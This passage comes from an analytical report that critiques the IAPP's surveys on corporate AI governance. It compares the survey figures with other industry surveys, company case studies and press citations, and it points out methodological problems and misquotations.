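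Organizations with a C-suite leader were slightly more likely than average to have a committee, and far more likely than those with a senior manager in that role. Their confidence was below average, but about the same as under vice presidents, whom the IAPP associates with mature programs. Much of the shortfall comes from respondents who said the law didn't apply. Without them, confidence was 72% under C-suite leaders and 75% on average. Only organizations with a senior vice president in the role were well above average on both measures.

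The IAPP may have mistaken small companies for immature ones. Of the organizations where a C-suite executive leads AI governance, 26% had annual revenue below $100 million, compared with 15% of all organizations working on AI governance. A company with few layers of management may have no senior vice president to give that job to.

The one-page infographic gives nearly the opposite impression about rank. It reports 71% confidence where the leader is "at least a senior vice president", which would include the C-suite, but that figure is for senior vice presidents alone. Including the two higher ranks lowers it to about 66%.

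### The seven case studies

The case studies describe how seven companies organized AI governance, in what order, and sometimes why, which the survey can't show.

Mastercard's privacy and data strategy teams began working together to prepare for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In 2022, after almost five years of cooperation, the company combined them into a central AI governance program. The core team screens AI projects from every department and focuses on those that use personal information or could harm people, society or the company's reputation. It calls in specialists as needed, such as an intellectual property lawyer if a project might infringe someone's rights.

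Mastercard sends potentially high-risk projects to its AI and Data Council, a group of senior leaders co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. The council and the core team then tell the department what it must do to reduce the risk. Most projects never need senior leaders' attention, which helps explain how a small team can oversee a large company. The example also shows what a committee might do in practice, which the survey's yes-or-no answer doesn't show.

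Boston Consulting Group (BCG) built its process around software that it developed after comparing commercial products and finding that none met its needs. The IAPP and Credo AI deserve some credit for publishing this, since Credo AI sells such products. BCG's tool lists every internal and client project and gives consultants a first estimate of the risks before work begins. If the project goes ahead, specialists in areas such as engineering, security, data protection and law assess it fully and record the safeguards that the developers must build in. Executives responsible for a project can use the tool to track how its risks change.

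BCG counts some projects as high-risk even where the law doesn't, such as those that may involve children. A chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives oversee these decisions. Building custom software made sense for BCG partly because it uses the software for all its digital risks and for client work. A company with only a few AI projects might not recover the cost.

The department in charge of AI governance can change for reasons unrelated to performance. At Randstad, responsibility gradually moved away from IT after the chief technology officer left. Legal and IT had worked together on a set of AI principles in 2019, and the IAPP doesn't suggest that IT had done the job badly. A survey taken after the move would simply count Randstad as another company where lawyers or privacy staff lead.

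Randstad now has a working group for daily tasks and a steering committee for major decisions. The committee pays special attention to projects that cross borders, because laws and attitudes toward AI in hiring differ between countries. A separate Data Ethics Advisory Board considers ethical questions on its own initiative or at the committee's request.

The other four cases are less detailed about how decisions are made:

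- TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, runs outside AI models on its own platform to protect its data. Any employee can join its "Purple Team", which looks for weaknesses in AI tools before release.
- IBM extended the system it had used for privacy assessments to cover AI. An AI Ethics Board makes decisions about policy.
- Kroll, a financial and risk advisory firm, has a working group of lawyers, data scientists, security experts and others for its own use of AI. It also sells AI governance services.
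- Cohere builds safeguards into the models it develops. Customers can run the models privately, where Cohere has no access to their data, so they need safeguards of their own.

The case studies give better reasons to involve privacy teams than the confidence figures do. IBM could adapt an existing assessment process instead of inventing one, and Mastercard had years of cooperation to build on. Joe Jones, the IAPP's research director, said in an interview carried by Treasury & Risk that companies were similarly using the GDPR's data protection assessments as a basis for the AI Act's assessments of effects on fundamental rights. This gives privacy staff a head start with documents and procedures, though they may still need engineers to test whether a model works.

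The IAPP also sees a common sequence in the newer programs. A company starts with small uses of AI and a written policy but no dedicated staff. Once it decides AI is central to its strategy, it assigns or hires people and introduces training. This sequence gives more information about timing than the survey does, but it is based on seven companies, too few to show how common it is.

The companies also aren't representative. The IAPP doesn't explain how it chose them, and each account presents the company's program favorably. Kroll and BCG have a commercial reason to appear good at managing AI risk, because they advise clients on it or build AI systems for them. The case studies all omit how many projects the company rejected, how often its reviewers missed a problem and what the program cost. They include no program that failed and none in which IT is clearly in charge, so they can't show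 whether privacy departments do the job better.

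## How the figures compare with other surveys and how they are cited

The IAPP has surveyed its members about AI governance every year since 2023, but it keeps changing the questions, so most of its figures can't be compared from year to year.

### The IAPP's surveys since 2023

In 2023, 60% of respondents said their organization had a dedicated AI governance function or would likely establish one within 12 months, as LaLonde and Kanthasamy reported. In 2024, 77% said theirs was working on AI governance. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since two random samples of about 500 and 671 people would seldom differ by more than 5 points. But the questions were different, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure growth in AI governance. A company where a privacy lawyer reviews chatbots between other tasks is working on AI governance without having a dedicated function. A company that plans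 to set up a team within a year but hasn't started any work would count toward the 60% but not the 77%. The IAPP also didn't survey a fixed set of organizations, so some of the difference may come from who replied each year.

Much of the 60% consisted of organizations that only planned to set up an AI governance function. In an infographic on the 2023 survey, the IAPP (2024) reported that 32% of respondents who were totally confident in their company's privacy compliance worked where such a function already existed, compared with 12% of those who weren't at all confident. If the rates for the other groups fell between these two, at most 32% of organizations had a function, and at least 28 of the 60 percentage points represented organizations that only planned one.

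In 2023, 56% of respondents believed their organization didn't understand the benefits and risks of AI. LaLonde and Kanthasamy give this once as a share of all respondents and once as a share of those who used AI. The second is more likely to be right, because the figure appears in a list of problems with running an AI governance program. In 2024, 49% named poor understanding of AI as an obstacle, but that question apparently went to organizations working on AI governance, so the lower figure doesn't show that understanding improved.

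The figures on who leads AI governance have the same problem. The privacy function led it at 16% of organizations in 2023 and 22% in 2024, but the earlier figure seems to cover all organizations, while the later one probably covers only those working on AI governance. Since 22% of the 77% working on AI governance is about 17% of all organizations, privacy's share may hardly have changed.

It is harder to explain why the share of respondents who named a lack of professional training and certification as a challenge fell from 33% in 2023 to 13% in 2024. The share who named a shortage of qualified professionals stayed at 31%. The IAPP printed an advertisement for the AIGP directly below the 2023 training figure, but the exam had been on sale for only a few weeks by the 2024 survey, so it can't have done much to meet the demand. Changes to the list of obstacles may account for part of the drop.

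The best evidence of a trend is LaLonde and Kanthasamy's report that AI governance rose from ninth place among strategic privacy priorities in 2022 to second in 2023. The IAPP asked about these priorities in both years, so the rise probably reflects a real change in what privacy teams cared about, though not necessarily in what their employers did.

The 2025 survey had 74 questions, ran from April to June and drew more than 600 responses. Jones and colleagues widened the subject to "digital governance", which also includes privacy, cybersecurity and online safety. They classed 35% of organizations as "analog", meaning that teams work in isolation, 48% as "augmented" and 17% as "aligned", the most coordinated level. These levels come closer to a maturity scale than anything in the Profession Report, but they don't measure AI governance separately.

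The full 2025 report is for members only. Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy services, summarized it in *IAPP’s 2025 Organizational Digital Governance Report* and gave 68% as the share of organizations that include AI governance in their framework. This figure and the earlier 60% and 77% don't show a trend, because they come from different questions. The 60% figure concerned a dedicated AI governance function, the 77% figure current work on AI governance, and the 68% figure its place in a wider framework.

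The IAPP surveyed members again from February to April 2026, and more than 600 people from 50 countries and territories responded (Jones, 2026, *RegTech Report 2026*). Nearly 600 of them chose the three most important risks to digital governance from a list of 22. The IAPP's *Navigate* (2026) ranks political deprioritizing of governance and compliance first, at 24%. A lack of budget and resources was chosen by 20%, and deprioritizing by businesses by 18%.

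The 20% is far below the 48% that Captain Compliance gives for budget constraints in 2025, but this doesn't mean that money worries eased, because the 2026 survey let respondents choose only three risks. The ten 2025 percentages that the company lists add up to 438%, so the average respondent that year must have chosen more than four. At least some of these percentages appear to be copied accurately, since the IAPP's *Navigate* (2025) also gives 58% for the top risk, privacy and data protection.

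LaLonde and Jones (2026) add in *Digital Risk Report 2026* that 77% of respondents chose at least one organizational risk, such as outdated processes or a small budget. The match with the 77% working on AI governance is a coincidence. A high figure is expected because each respondent had three choices. If seven of the 22 risks were organizational, for example, people choosing at random would include at least one about 70% of the time.

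Newer figures on budgets probably exist, since LaLonde told members in a call for responses to the 2026 survey that the results would help them compare their team's budget and resources with those of their peers. But the IAPP's public summaries of the Digital Risk Report (October 2026) and the RegTech Report (September 2026) give no figures on AI governance staffing, budgets or use of tools. *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (Casovan, 2026) covers companies that sell AI governance products and services, not the organizations that buy them. The IAPP doesn't appear to have published another Profession Report, so its most detailed public figures on AI governance still date from spring 2024.

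### Surveys of other professionals

Several organizations surveyed other groups of professionals in 2026. ISACA (2026), an association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, asked more than 3,400 professionals about AI at work in its AI Pulse Poll. Cisco (2026), which makes networking and security products, surveyed more than 5,200 IT, technology and security professionals with privacy duties. The trade publication Compliance Week and the software company konaAI ran a smaller survey, the *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026).

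| Survey | Respondents | What the publisher or partner sells | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, 2024 | 671 people, from a survey of IAPP members | AI governance training and certification | 77% are working on AI governance |
| ISACA, 2026 | More than 3,400 people in audit, governance, security, privacy and technology | AI courses and three AI credentials | 38% have a formal, comprehensive AI policy |
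| Cisco, 2026 | More than 5,200 people in 12 markets | Networking and security products | 23% lack a dedicated AI governance committee |
| Compliance Week, 2026 | 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit | Compliance software (konaAI) | About 25% have a strong governance framework |

The IAPP's 77% and ISACA's 38% are compatible, because a company can work on AI governance long before it has a comprehensive policy. Another 30% of ISACA's respondents reported a limited policy, so 68% had some policy. Some of the 25% with no active policy may have been drafting one, and the IAPP would count those respondents as working on AI governance too.

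The IAPP's own figures also fall as the questions get stricter. In its survey, 77% of respondents reported working on AI governance, 39% reported having a committee, and 8% reported recruiting an AI governance professional. The same people answered all three questions, so the drop isn't due to different respondents.

The figures for committees are harder to reconcile. In the Cisco survey, 23% of organizations lacked a committee, so up to 77% had one, about twice the IAPP's figure from two years earlier. Companies probably formed many committees in the meantime, but differences in respondents and question wording could also explain part of the gap.

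Cisco also reports that only 12% describe existing committees as "mature and proactive". It isn't clear whether this is a share of all organizations or only of those with a committee, but either way, more than five in six committees are not described this way. That is a reason to doubt the Profession Report's use of committees as a sign of maturity at larger companies.

All these surveys suggest that oversight lags behind the use of AI. In ISACA's poll, 90% believed that employees at their organization used AI, while 38% said it had a comprehensive policy. Compliance Week found that more than 83% used AI tools. EY (2026), the IAPP's partner on the 2023 survey, surveyed senior AI executives and also concluded that controls were not keeping pace with deployment. The exact size of the gap means little, because one employee using a chatbot counts as use, while a comprehensive policy takes months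 of work.

ISACA's questions about emergencies are more concrete. Of its respondents, 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting one down. Some may have colleagues who know, but many of these respondents work in security, audit or governance, where people should know whom to call.

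The publishers all sell training, advice or software that could help close a gap, so they stand to gain from reporting one. This makes evidence from company records useful. In the check of US money managers' filings discussed earlier, 32% of the firms that disclosed using AI also disclosed a formal governance policy, close to ISACA's 38%.

ISACA's figures also give better evidence of growth than the IAPP's because they compare the same measures in both years. The share with a formal, comprehensive policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, and the share that trained all employees on AI rose from 22% to 33%. However, ISACA doesn't say that the same people answered both times.

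The share of respondents who say their budget is too small varies widely between surveys. In a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, ISACA (2026) found that 43% considered their privacy budget underfunded. The IAPP's figure in 2024 was 74%, but the IAPP asked a slightly different question, whether the budget was less than sufficient. The IAPP's finding that 64% considered their AI governance budget insufficient may also depend heavily on who its members are and how the question was worded.

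Job postings can be used to check survey results without relying on how people rate their employers. For *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected US privacy job postings from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept 1,143 whose titles matched a list of privacy-related terms and whose descriptions included privacy duties, then searched the text for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". More than half mentioned AI.

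This supports the IAPP's finding that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy jobs. But some postings may mention AI only to describe the company's products, and the researchers didn't measure how accurately their search terms identified AI duties. They also looked only at privacy jobs, so the study can't show how much of the work goes to engineers or IT staff, and the IAPP's survey has a similar limitation.

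### Citations in the press and in research

The legal press provided the most careful news coverage. In *AI Governance Efforts Hindered By Organizations’ Lack of Understanding, Budget*, Sherman (2025) reported for Legaltech News that 77% of "participants" said their organization was working on AI governance, and named both publishers. The reprint in Treasury & Risk gives the number of respondents and the survey date but leaves out Credo AI, so readers don't learn that a software vendor helped publish the report. It also describes the 671 respondents as coming "from different organizations", although the IAPP hasn't said that it limited each employer to one response.

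The public summary of Cybersecurity Law Report's *Benchmarking AI Governance Practices and Challenges* (2025) correctly refers to "more than 670 individuals" but doesn't give the survey date. It credits the survey jointly to the IAPP and Credo AI, although the questions were part of the IAPP's annual questionnaire.

Captain Compliance's *Unveiling the Future of AI Governance* (2025) makes more serious mistakes. It gives the correct survey date but calls the publication the "AI Governance in Practice Report 2025", an incorrect title that appears in the page footer. It describes 77% of respondents as "77% of organizations". It also presents 88% to 90% as rates of AI use, when these were the shares of AI users working on AI governance.

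The company also writes that committees reduce problems with unclear mandates by 41%. In the Profession Report, 41% is the share of organizations with an unclear mandate that had a committee, which doesn't show that committees reduce the problem. The published article includes a note to "WordPress users" about its subheadings and bolded statistics, so probably no one edited it carefully.

AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* (May 2026) states that 67% of companies give privacy the main responsibility for AI governance, but the Profession Report's figure is 22%. The 67% almost certainly comes from the IAPP's infographic, where it is the share of respondents confident of complying with the EU AI Act among those whose privacy function leads AI governance. The infographic labels the number "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function", which is easy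 to misread on its own.

Academic authors have made mistakes too. Yener and colleagues write that 77% reported active work on AI governance "by 2025", but the survey was conducted in 2024. They also cite the IAPP for the claim that 68% of companies report more demand for people skilled in AI governance and data ethics. That figure probably comes from the IAPP's privacy report on the 2024 survey, which found that 68% of respondents with new duties had taken on AI governance. Since 80% of all respondents had new duties, about 54% of all respondents had taken on AI governance. The figure describes respondents' workload rather than companies' demand for staff.

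Some of these errors begin with the IAPP's own publicity. In the headline of a 2023 press release, the IAPP said that "60% of organizations" had an AI governance function or would likely establish one, and it used the same shorthand for the 77% in its 2025 infographic. The doubtful claim that 98% of organizations need additional employees doesn't seem to have spread as far. Captain Compliance comes closest to repeating it, by describing the average of 9.8 people needed as "hires". No regulator or government body is known to have cited the Profession Report.

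### Criticism

The Profession Report's methods also appear to have drawn no published criticism, and so no formal reply from the IAPP. Troester-Falk's opinion piece on the IAPP's website, *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, is about which parts of AI governance belong to privacy teams, not how the IAPP measures that work.

Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias" but that privacy teams were clearly "getting pulled into AI governance". The conclusion about privacy teams is reasonable because privacy professionals know their own workload, but they are a much less reliable source on how often another department is in charge of AI governance.

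"A little" may also understate the problem. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) reports that at least 77% of the more than 1,600 respondents to the IAPP's spring 2025 salary survey held an IAPP certification. The governance survey is a separate questionnaire, but if it attracts similar people, most of its respondents are certified by the IAPP, which also publishes the results.
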